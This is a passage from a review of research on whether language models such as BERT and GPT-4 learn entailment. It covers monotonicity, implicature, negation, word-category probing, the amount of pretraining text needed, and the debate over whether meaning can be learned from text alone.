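However, BERT did not learn the full rule from these examples. MED has 240 pairs in which two downward expressions cancel out. "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the tenors" entails the same sentence with "male singers" in place of "tenors", because "none" and "fewer than three" each reverse the direction. BERT's accuracy on these pairs fell from 74.2% to 28.7% after the extra training. It was probably right at first because it ignored both reversals, and wrong afterwards because it applied a single reversal whenever a sentence contained a downward expression. BERT also failed to distinguish "few", which is downward monotone, from "a few", which is not, giving the same answers when Yanaka and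 colleagues replaced one with the other.

Yanaka and colleagues suspect that such models cannot connect a word like "few" to the part of the sentence it affects. The models' failure on double reversals could also come from another training gap, if the added examples rarely contained any.

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) reported more hopeful results in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*. They used formal rules to generate eight sets of sentences covering negation, "and", quantifiers, counting, conditionals, comparatives and monotonicity. In one example, the premise lists the people Nellie has visited, and the hypothesis is that she has visited more than ten. BERT did poorly on these sets after ordinary NLI training, but with a few more minutes of training it mastered the logic and monotonicity sets and kept its scores on the standard benchmarks.

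The logic sets used different names of people and places for training and testing, so BERT had not memorized particular sentences. But the same templates produced the training and test sentences, and the monotonicity sentences use only 119 different words. MED's sentences are more varied, which may be why BERT improved less on them.

### What a speaker implies or takes for granted

Some inferences depend on how people use sentences as well as on what they literally mean. If someone says "Jo ate some of the cake", listeners usually infer that Jo didn't eat all of it, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. It is not a logical entailment, since the speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction.

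A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and so do "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" An ordinary entailment would disappear under negation or in a question.

Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, tested both kinds of inference with IMPPRES, a set of about 25,500 sentence pairs generated from templates. Each implicature pair has two acceptable labels. For example, going from "some" to "not all" is neutral if "some" is read literally, but an entailment if the reader draws the implicature. Control pairs, such as "all" and "none", test whether a model can handle the words' literal meanings.

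BERT-large, fine-tuned on MNLI, got nearly all the implicature controls right. On the pairs with "some" and "all", 55% of its answers matched the implicature, 36% matched the literal meaning and 9% matched neither. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, as it did "good" and "excellent", so it could not draw an implicature from the difference. The controls did not reveal this failure of word meaning, because a model can classify "excellent" and "not excellent" as contradictory without treating "excellent" as stronger than "good".

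BERT's results on presuppositions were either very good or very bad. It always inferred that the owner of a cat has a cat, and it also handled the presupposition of "only". But it almost never inferred from "Both flowers that bloomed died" that exactly two flowers had bloomed.

Jeretič and colleagues tested whether BERT kept a presupposition under negation or in a question, using only items on which it had passed two checks. It had to recognise that "Did Jo's cat go?" leaves open whether the cat went, and that "Jo's cat went" entails "Jo has a cat". BERT then inferred the presupposition, here that Jo has a cat, from the question at least 80% of the time. Word overlap alone can't explain this, because the question also shares its words with "Jo's cat went", which BERT had correctly judged not to follow. But BERT was unreliable when the hypothesis named a different owner, such as Amy, so it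 had not fully grasped the presupposition.

Jeretič and colleagues argue that this knowledge came mainly from pretraining, because MNLI has so few examples. Three experts examined 200 MNLI pairs, and at least two agreed on only 8 presuppositions and 3 implicatures. Only one of these, a presupposition about possession, was of a type that IMPPRES tests. One pair in 200 would still mean about 2,000 in MNLI's full training set, so BERT may have learned more about cases like Jo's cat from fine-tuning than Jeretič and colleagues suggest. Their argument is stronger for "only" and "some", which the sample did not cover.

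### Simple inferences in prompted models

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked chat models and similar systems to judge inferences that people find trivial. They gave no solved examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Type of pair | Correct label | People | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | Llama 2, 70B | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
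|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her brother was singing" / "Someone was singing" | entailment | 100 | 39 | 53 | 31 | 100 |
| MED pairs that follow | entailment | 89 | 25 | 43 | 36 | 70 |
| MED pairs that do not follow | neutral | 94 | 28 | 42 | 35 | 56 |
| "Mike allegedly worked all night" / "Mike worked all night" | neutral | 100 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 38 |

All the pairs in a row have the same correct label, so a model that favours one answer scores high in some rows and low in others. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 84% on the "someone" pairs and 70% on the pairs with "allegedly" and similar adverbs, while the June version scored 100% and 38%. The June version leaned towards "entailment" and the March version towards "neutral", so the difference in scores need not mean that either handles the meaning of "allegedly" better.

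Basmov and colleagues also put each premise inside a longer sentence. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" still entails that something hit a light post, but "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" does not. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" more often after both verbs like "realize" and verbs like "suspect". GPT-4 answered "entailment" less often after verbs like "suspect" on the MED pairs, but still did so 97% of the time on the "someone" pairs. This resembles the constituent heuristic in HANS, where large models accepted a clause as true even after "if".

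Basmov and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn these inferences in pretraining or in later tuning. The claim about pretraining goes beyond their evidence. Accuracy on a sample of SNLI was only 71% with their main prompt and 61% with the Llama 2 prompt, so the models had trouble with the task in general. Basmov and colleagues sensibly left out solved examples, because a model could copy the pattern within each group, but Madaan and colleagues found that base models often fail without an example and succeed with one. The chat models' further training could also have introduced a bias towards one label, as Basmov and colleagues acknowledge.

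### Giving the model the word relations

If a model fails because it doesn't know how two words are related, telling it should help. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, tried this with relations from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts and the links between them. For each pair of sentences, a program looked up links between the words of the premise and those of the hypothesis. It sorted them into four groups:

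- hypothesis words that are more general than a premise word or mean the same, such as "animal" for "dog"
- words that exclude each other, such as "walk" and "jog"
- hypothesis words that are more specific than a premise word
- hypothesis words with no known link to the premise

The researchers asked the model the question four times, each time with one group of links in the prompt. A decision tree, a set of yes/no rules learned from labelled pairs, then combined the four answers into one. This system raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 on SNLI from 63.1% to 74.7%, and that of the smaller Llama 3.2 on SICK from 67.0% to 78.2%. The medium-sized version of Microsoft's Phi-3, which already scored 87.4% on SNLI, gained almost nothing.

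Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez take the gains as a sign that the models lacked knowledge of word relations. Their other results point to the decision tree as the source of the gains. A majority vote over the four answers was about as accurate as the ordinary prompt, or less accurate. On a diagnostic set of 1,104 pairs, Llama 3.2 scored 59.8% with ConceptNet's direct links in the prompt and 60.0% without them. Sorting the links into groups raised accuracy to 61.5%, and using the tree raised it to 63.5%. The tree was trained on correct labels, so it could also have corrected a bias in the model's answers, such as choosing "contradiction" too often. Comparing it with a tree trained on four answers to ordinary prompts would show how much the links themselves contribute. As they stand, the results suggest that these models had already learned most of the relations they needed, as BERT had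 on MoNLI.

### Negation in recent models

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues found GPT-3 and similar models insensitive to negation. Larger models were no better, or even worse, unless they were trained on instructions.

By late 2026, some quite small models handled simple negation well. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models one or three assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or could not be determined. If John did not visit a place, the claim that he visited it is false, but the claim that he visited another place is undetermined. A model must therefore check whether the two sentences describe the same event before it compares their negations.

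Three of seven small open models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B, scored above 85% on every test. Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time when given three assumptions, only one of which was relevant. Adding or removing "not" in an irrelevant assumption almost never changed its answer, so it was not merely associating "not" with "false".

The other four models scored below 60% when the events did not match. They answered "true" or "false" too often when the assumption left the claim open, much as older models mislabelled neutral pairs.

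The wording of a negation can still matter too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether it was negated with a prefix, such as "un-", or with the separate word "not".

Doan and colleagues kept the subject, verb and object the same in their matching pairs, so their test does not require a model to reverse the relation between "flower" and "plant". GPT-4's scores on MED pairs are some evidence that this reversal was still a weakness in 2023, but weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

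## Tests of what pretraining contributes before any NLI training

Most of the BERT results so far come from models fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI, so the models' errors could come from pretraining or from the labelled pairs. Testing the pretrained model without fine-tuning rules out the labelled pairs as a source. The simplest way to do this with BERT is to have it fill in a blank, as it did in pretraining.

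### A robin is a ___

A researcher gives the model "A robin is a ___" and reads the probability it assigns to each word in its vocabulary. If "bird" is the most probable, the model must have picked up the connection between "robin" and "bird" in pretraining. A model needs the same connection to infer "Ana saw a bird" from "Ana saw a robin".

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2020) tested two BERT models on 18 nouns and nine categories from a 1983 psychology experiment. The larger model ranked the right category first for 44% of the nouns, and both models ranked it in their top five for all 18. Every miss repeated the noun, giving a true sentence such as "A daisy is a daisy".

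Adding "not" hardly changed the answers:

| Sentence | BERT-large's first three completions |
|---|---|
| A robin is a ___ | bird, robin, person |
| A robin is not a ___ | robin, bird, penguin |
| A hammer is a ___ | hammer, tool, weapon |
| A hammer is not a ___ | hammer, weapon, tool |

Ettinger also compared the probabilities of two completions, the right category and a wrong one, such as "bird" and "tree". BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in every sentence without "not" and in none of the sentences with it.

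Part of the reason may be that people have no reason to write that a robin is not a tree, so a good predictor of text would not give "tree" a high probability there. BERT did better on sentences that someone might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is not very easy". On these, with and without "not", BERT-large rated the true word more likely 87.5% of the time. On less natural sentences, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad", it did so in none of the negative cases. The two sets together use only 16 sentence frames, so the percentages are rough. People show a similar effect. In the 1983 experiment, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word indicated that people expected "bird" more than "tree" after "A robin is not a", although people with time to think know which sentence is true.

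These results help explain why BERT ignored "not" on MoNLI after training on SNLI. Its knowledge of how the words are related and its tendency to ignore "not" probably both came from pretraining.

Ettinger's test of word order is relevant to HANS in a similar way. The word "served" fits "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" better than the same sentence with "customer" and "waitress" swapped. BERT-large gave the fitting word a higher probability in the original order than in the swapped one for 86% of the items, but the difference exceeded one percentage point for only 43%. The pretrained model is therefore weakly sensitive to who does what to whom.

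BERT's complete failure on negation was not typical of pretrained models. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) repeated Ettinger's tests on 17 models, and only BERT and a compressed copy of it scored zero on the simple negated sentences. But the other models were still not good at negation. In another of the paper's tests, a model had to choose between "not" and "really" in sentences like "It was ___ sane, it was really insane". The four sizes of GPT-2 scored between 53% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. The largest GPT-2's score ranged from 48% to 61% depending on how the question was worded.

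### Singular, plural and "such as"

Eighteen nouns are too few to show how far BERT's knowledge of categories extends. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) extended the list to 576 nouns and had BERT choose among the nine categories. BERT was right for 67.5% of the nouns in the singular ("A car is a ___") but only 44.1% in the plural ("Cars are ___", for which it chose "trees"). It got both forms right for 36.6% of the nouns.

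Ravichander and colleagues conclude that BERT has no systematic knowledge of categories and may largely be recalling sentences it has read. In support, they found that accuracy rose to 78% for pairs that occur on Wikipedia in the form "x is a y". But such pairs may also be more familiar in general, so the higher score doesn't prove that BERT memorized those sentences.

An even simpler method did nearly as well. Ravichander and colleagues took word2vec, a set of word vectors much like GloVe, and picked the category whose vector was closest to the noun's. This gave the right answer for 60.6% of the singular nouns and 54.7% of the plural ones, and the plural score was higher than BERT's. Choosing "bird" for "robin" can therefore show only that the two words are related, while entailment also requires knowing which is more general.

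The plural test may understate what BERT knows, because a noun is an unusual continuation of "Cars are". Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, showed how much the wording matters. They asked the smaller BERT for the categories of 863 words, this time letting it choose from its whole vocabulary:

| Wording, with "apple" as the example | Right category ranked first |
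|---|---|
| An apple is a type of ___ | 16.2% |
| An apple is a ___ | 30.3% |
| My favorite ___ is an apple | 35.7% |
| a ___, such as an apple | 48.3% |
| An apple is a ___. So is a pear. | 51.7% |

Excluding answers that repeated the word itself raised the last figure to 57.4%. The second example word is a hint because it rules out some meanings of the first. For example, pairing "orange" with "purple" shows that "orange" means the colour, not the fruit.

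The wording "is a type of" states the question most precisely but got the worst results. With it, BERT offered "wine", "coffee" and "grape" as categories for "mauve". Writers use "such as" to give examples of a category, so BERT had probably met many sentences like that in pretraining. Some of the answers marked wrong with this wording were also reasonable, such as "felony" for "embezzlement". A low score with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a word relation. Prompts can recover a good deal when used well. *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models* (Jain and Espinosa Anke, 2022) used them to build whole hierarchies of categories, and its results beat those of some systems trained for the purpose.

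### A comparison with people

Unlike these studies, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) gave people the same questions as the models. It covered six relations: more general words, more specific words, wholes, parts, antonyms and synonyms. Combining 40 wordings with over 1,200 nouns produced 10,507 questions, such as "a wall is a part of a ___". Four of the 48 participants answered each question, each giving up to five nouns. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

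The main score is the share of questions whose first answer is correct, averaged over wordings and then over nouns. People scored 0.90 on antonyms and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the other relations. The smaller Llama was the best model on antonyms, with a score of 0.57. On the other relations, the best models scored around 0.30, less than half the human score in most cases.

The models did better on antonyms than on any other relation by every measure, but they sometimes gave antonyms when a different relation was needed. To complete "an answer is similar to a ___", people wrote "response", "reply" and "solution", but five of the six models ranked "question" first. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because antonyms often occur together, as in "day or night". After fine-tuning, BERT rarely confused entailment with contradiction on the word-replacement test of Glockner and colleagues, a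 mistake it would make if it could not tell synonyms from antonyms. Pretraining must therefore have given BERT most of what it needed to tell them apart, even though fill-in-the-blank questions don't always reveal it.

The comparison also favours people in two ways. The participants knew they had to supply nouns, while the models were just continuing a text. For "an answer is similar to", for example, the second answers from the two Llama models were "in" and "but". Cao and colleagues also pooled the four people's answers and counted the most frequent one as their first answer, which removes some individual mistakes.

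Model size made surprisingly little difference. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa scored 0.04 to 0.09 higher than the small ones on the main measure, but the larger Llama scored only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than the smaller one, despite having almost nine times as many parameters. The smaller Llama was usually better on antonyms and on more general words. Larger Llama models do better on NLI when given a solved example, so the low scores here are probably due in part to the form of the question.

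Less is known about other large models. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tseng and others that tested GPT-3 and Pythia, a family of open models, and scored each answer by its WordNet distance from the correct word. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 0.51 out of 1 for naming the more general noun and 0.28 for naming the more general verb. The leading models of 2026 could follow an instruction to answer with a noun, but there appear to be no published results for them on the test by Cao and colleagues.

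### How much text it takes

Researchers can also measure what pretraining contributes by varying the amount of pretraining data. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the standard RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

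The models learned most of the grammar tested from relatively little text. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Models trained on 100 million words scored within nine points of people, and increasing the training text to 30 billion words added only six points. However, no version properly learned the rules for quantifiers, which matter for inference. For example, these rules allow "Nobody ate more than two cookies" but not "Nobody ate at least two cookies."

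Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned each version on five language understanding tasks. Two of these, RTE and CommitmentBank, are forms of NLI. CommitmentBank tests whether a writer is committed to the truth of a clause. On most of the five tasks, scores rose fastest after the first billion words, and CommitmentBank was the only one where they showed any sign of levelling off at 30 billion. Every version had the same labelled examples, so the gains must have come from pretraining.

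Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The extra text may supply common-sense knowledge, since performance on a pronoun test that requires such knowledge also improved only between 1 and 30 billion words. Alternatively, the models may represent grammar early and learn to use it much later.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the standard RoBERTa's training text also included news and web pages, while the versions trained on fewer words had only Wikipedia and self-published books. Zhang and colleagues also point to a contrary result for T5, which did about as well on such tasks when trained repeatedly on 500 million words as when trained on 34 billion. The number of training steps may therefore matter as much as the amount of distinct text.

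### Learning which cues to prefer

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested the second explanation with the same small versions of RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each one on sentences that either of two rules could label correctly. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every sentence labelled 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features, so the model's label showed which rule it had learned. They used 20 such tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature with a superficial one such as sentence length or capital letters.

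To score the answers, Warstadt and colleagues used the Matthews correlation between the model's labels and those of the grammatical rule:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the sentences correctly labelled 1 and 0, and FP and FN count those wrongly labelled 1 and 0. A model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 1, and one that always follows the superficial rule scores −1. If half the sentences belong to each label and the model labels 75% of each half correctly, it scores 0.5.

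Most versions, including many with little pretraining, learned the grammatical rule when only that rule fitted the training sentences. When both rules fitted, the versions pretrained on up to a billion words mostly used the superficial one. Only the standard RoBERTa tended towards the grammatical rule, and even it often used the superficial one.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. The billion-word version switched to that rule once these sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word versions needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the million-word version never fully switched.

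MNLI falls within this range, since Tu and colleagues count about 0.2% of its training pairs as contradicting the word-overlap shortcut. If NLI works like these simpler tasks, a model with little pretraining would keep the shortcut and one with much more would learn from the exceptions, which is roughly what Tu and colleagues found on HANS. The training-gap explanation depends partly on pretraining, since the same gap in the labelled data does less harm to a model pretrained on more text. NLI probably needs more text than these tasks because it combines grammar with word meaning and knowledge of the world. Warstadt and colleagues dropped a task about spotting antonyms in a sentence because only the standard RoBERTa could learn it.

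### Small models in the BabyLM Challenge

The annual BabyLM Challenge shows what researchers can get from small amounts of text when they try. In its two standard tracks, entrants pretrain on at most 10 million or 100 million words, roughly the amount a child hears. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, say the challenge aims to connect research on human cognition with language model pretraining. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) says that models may go through the text ten times, and that a model by Edman and Fraser won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025.

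That model learns by filling in blanks, like BERT, but the choice of words to hide changes during training. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) reports that it scored 62.3% on MNLI and 63.3% on RTE after fine-tuning, while the organisers' strongest comparable model scored 51.4% and 57.5%. These are low scores. In the audit by Poliak and colleagues, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got about 55% on MNLI, so the organisers' model did no better than a model that never reads the premise, and the winner did only about seven points better. This comparison is approximate because the amounts of labelled data may have differed. Still, the better pretraining method raised the MNLI score by eleven points with no more text, so the number of words alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

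*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compares four models pretrained on 100 million words and tested without fine-tuning. They scored between 74% and 78% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but only between 53% and 58% on COMPS, where guessing gives 50%. COMPS tests whether a model assigns properties to the right things and extends them to new members of a category. This agrees with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that models need far less text to learn grammar than to learn the knowledge many inferences rely on.

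### Facts inserted during pretraining

A pretrained BERT gives "fly" a fairly high probability in "Robins can ___". It might have learned this from sentences about robins flying, or inferred it from "Robins are birds" and "Birds can fly". In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022) tried to find out which by adding premises to BERT's training text and checking whether BERT then gave the conclusions a higher probability.

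They pretrained a BERT model from scratch for a million steps and saved a copy every 50,000. They then gave each copy a single further training step on a batch of text containing 20 premises, such as "Birds can fly". If θ stands for the model's weights before this step and θ′ for its weights after it, the effect on a conclusion h is

log p(h | θ′) − log p(h | θ).

If the step raised the probability of "fly" after "Robins can" from 2% to 3%, for example, the effect would be ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The probability might rise somewhat just because the added sentence was about animals, so Porada and colleagues also measured the effect on a control word from a neighbouring category, such as "swim", which applies to fish. They used 711 sets of premises and conclusions.

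If BERT had been learning to draw inferences, the gap between "fly" and "swim" should have widened as pretraining went on, but it did not. By the end, adding "Birds can fly" raised the probability of both words equally after "Robins can", and adding "Robins are birds" raised the control word more than the correct one. The control words' lower starting probabilities could explain this, but Porada and colleagues found no difference between correct and control words when they compared ranks instead. The added sentences did affect BERT, raising the probability of their own missing words more than that of the controls. BERT also came to favour the correct conclusions over the controls during normal pretraining. Porada and colleagues conclude that it learned such facts from words that occur together, without inferring them from other facts.

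The experiment is good evidence that models don't make one kind of inference, in which training on one sentence changes what the model has stored about another. People make this kind of inference when they learn that whales are mammals and conclude that whales have lungs. However, Porada and colleagues used only a single training step and tested only one form of inference.

NLI also differs because the input contains both the premise and the hypothesis, so the model can compare them without having stored anything new. BERT could do something closer to this after fine-tuning. Porada and colleagues' own BERT scored 89% on the original version of the same dataset, where a model learns from labelled examples to judge statements as true or false. Fine-tuning on NLI pairs doesn't explain such abilities by itself, since BERT did far worse on MoNLI when Geiger and colleagues replaced its pretrained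 weights with random ones.

The two sets of results are compatible if pretraining stores word relations and makes it easier to learn a rule for using them, but BERT does not apply that rule to its training text. In that case, the facts BERT stores about robins depend on what people have written about robins, and facts too obvious to write down are missing.

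## Whether entailment can be learned from text alone

Some linguists argue that a model cannot learn what sentences mean from text alone, however much it is trained on. If they are right, a pretrained model cannot have learned entailment as a relation between meanings, and something else must explain its success at NLI. Their critics reply that entailment affects what people write, and one group derived a formula for detecting those effects.

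### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language. They describe this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker can use e to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A model that only learns to predict text is trained on expressions without the intents, so they conclude that it has no way to learn how the two are related.

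Their best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has never come across coconuts or ropes, so it falls back on something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Later a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, and the octopus can't help.

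Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. Suppose a model is trained on every Java program on GitHub, but not on any examples of those programs running. They say it would be unfair to ask the model for a program's output, because nothing in its training data shows what programs do.

Bender and Koller argue only against the claim that pretraining alone is enough to learn meaning. They exempt models trained on NLI datasets, because the label "entailed" marks a relation of meaning between two texts and so provides information beyond form. A fine-tuned BERT could therefore learn some meaning without contradicting their argument. They also accept that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning" from plain text, though they cite its failure on HANS as a warning against reading much into high scores. Bender (2025) applied the same argument to GPT-3 and similar models in lecture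 slides.

*To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) notes that Bender and Koller thought simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model, but GPT-3 soon answered their arithmetic questions correctly. With some careful prompting, it also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear in their octopus thought experiment. Michael thinks these successes don't address their argument, because GPT-3 could have been repeating published advice about bears, and because Bender and Koller meant the octopus to illustrate what text lacks, not to serve as a test. Their position is hard to refute because they hold that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose a model trained only on form, so passing any particular test doesn't count against them.

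### Replies from what people choose to write

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the idea that text reveals meaning to the linguist Zellig Harris, who suggested in 1954 that words found in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Word-vector methods such as word2vec put this idea into practice. According to Millière, these methods capture the meanings of content words well but can't easily handle logical entailment or function words such as "not" and "every".

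In 2020, Michael and the linguist Christopher Potts replied to Bender and Koller with an argument about whole sentences. As Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, speakers try to be truthful and informative, so the sentences they put together carry information about meaning. After "I have two cats", hardly anyone continues with "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a normal continuation. To predict such continuations well, a model needs some way of telling which sentences conflict with earlier ones and which repeat them.

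Michael adds that meaning may still be learnable even if it is absent from the data, since statisticians routinely estimate quantities they never observe directly. Suppose the octopus has worked out from text where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these words refer to. It then comes ashore, and A shows it what "light", "warm" and "saturated" look like. It could now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". On this view, text can supply most of the structure of meaning, and a small amount of contact with the world supplies the rest.

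Code may even contain some of that contact, because programmers write unit tests, which state that a function gives a certain output for a certain input. A model that predicts the end of such a test is in effect working out what the function does. Bender and Koller accept this, but say the developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise unit tests. Michael doubts that it would need much help, since the tests are easy to spot and nearly always true.

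Ordinary writing is less reliable than unit tests. Michael points out that people mention the unusual more than the obvious, so "pigs fly" may be more common than "pigs walk". A model that predicts text well should reproduce this bias, as BERT may have done in fill-in-the-blank tests.

Another reply questions Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which requires a link to something outside language. Some philosophers, including Robert Brandom, hold that understanding a sentence is at least partly knowing what follows from it. If so, a model that can tell which sentences entail which others has grasped part of their meaning, even if it could not pick out a dog in a photograph. This narrower notion of meaning is the relevant one for NLI. "Ana owns a dog" entails "Ana owns an animal", and the label depends only on how the two sentences are related.

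Later contributions have mostly sided with the critics. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that an octopus lonely enough to join a conversation must already have some concept of communication, and that a language model can in principle come to understand language much as people do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys evidence about models of text, images, sound and neural signals, and concludes that statistical patterns in text can implicitly encode a connection to the world. In Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, Potts says that models seem to be "on the road to true understanding". None of these general positions explains how a model could get from the probabilities of texts to a judgment about entailment.

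### A limit on learning from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned the point about unit tests into a mathematical problem. They imagined a learner that can make unlimited queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Real text provides less information than this, so the learner's failures should also apply to language models.

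The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. Given an expression, it goes through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, then uses that string's position in the order to represent the expression's meaning. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value. A similar result holds for other relations of meaning, including entailment.

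If values can change with context, the learner can fail. Suppose a language contains a fixed secret number m, which may be infinite, and programs that check whether a number n is less than m. The learner can ask about only one value of n at a time. If every answer so far has been "yes", m could be infinite or slightly larger than the largest n tried, and the learner cannot tell which after any finite number of questions. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues give an English version, in which "There is a number" is followed by a sentence saying that some n is less than it.

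This proof shows less about NLI than the paper's title suggests. It requires the learner to be right in every possible context, and a model could fall short of that standard and still judge entailment between ordinary sentences very well. A person who didn't know m would also fail to meet it. If n has a known upper limit, the learner can find m quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

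### Deriving a test of entailment from redundancy

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reached a more positive result. They considered an ideal model, one that has learned the exact probability of every text, and asked whether those probabilities alone are enough to work out which sentences entail which. In their setup, entailment has its strict logical sense, and each writer believes that one particular situation holds. The model learns only from the mixture of texts that all the writers produce, without access to the situations themselves.

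They started with writers who pick at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John has zero, one, two or three cats, each equally likely, and writers know how many. They can write "John has at least one cat", write "John has at least two cats", or stop. If he has one cat, a writer has two options, the first sentence and stopping, so the chance of writing the first sentence twice is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If he has two or three cats, there are three options, and any particular sequence of two has a chance of 1/9. Averaging over the four situations gives:

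| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| at least two | at least one | (1/9 + 1/9) / 4 = 0.056 |
| at least two | at least two | (1/9 + 1/9) / 4 = 0.056 |
| at least one | at least two | (1/9 + 1/9) / 4 = 0.056 |
| at least one | at least one | (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/9) / 4 = 0.118 |

Writers who have just written "at least two" are as likely to continue with "at least one" as to repeat themselves, because "at least one" is true whenever "at least two" is. But after "at least one", they are more likely to repeat themselves than to continue with "at least two". Comparing these probabilities therefore shows that "at least two" entails "at least one", but not the reverse.

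Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore turned to writers who follow the principles of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Having written x in situation w, such a writer continues with y with a probability proportional to

exp(α × I(y | x, w) − c(y)).

Here I(y | x, w) is the information that y gives a reader who has already read x, c(y) is the effort of producing y (which grows with the length of y), and α is the weight the writer puts on being informative.

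The test follows in a few steps. If x entails y, a reader of x learns nothing new from y, so I is zero. Ending the text also tells the reader nothing, so I is zero for that too. The probability of continuing with y, divided by the probability of stopping, is then exp(c(end) − c(y)). This ratio is the same in every situation, so it also holds for the mixture of all writers' texts. If p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, and p(x, end) is the probability that it consists of x alone,

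p(x, y) / p(x, end) = exp(c(end) − c(y)).

Repeating y straight after y is just as uninformative, so p(y, y) / p(y, end) has the same value. The unknown costs cancel when one ratio is divided by the other. Taking logarithms gives the score

log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end),

which is 0 if x entails y. In other words, an entailed sentence is as redundant after x as it would be after itself.

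Suppose that people who have written "I have two cats" add "I have a cat" 0.01 times as often as they stop. If people who have written "I have a cat" repeat it 0.01 times as often as they stop, the two ratios are equal and the score is log 1, or 0. If the ratio for "One is orange" is 0.2 after "I have two cats" but 0.01 after itself, the score is log 20, or about 3.0. This score is high because "One is orange" adds new information. A contradiction such as "I don't have a cat" should score far below 0, because truthful writers almost never write it after "I have two cats".

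A score of 0 doesn't guarantee entailment. Merrill, Wu and colleagues mention a published correction to the 2022 result, according to which the score can also be 0 when y nearly contradicts x. Then y is false in most situations that fit x but very informative in the few where it is true, and the two effects can cancel.

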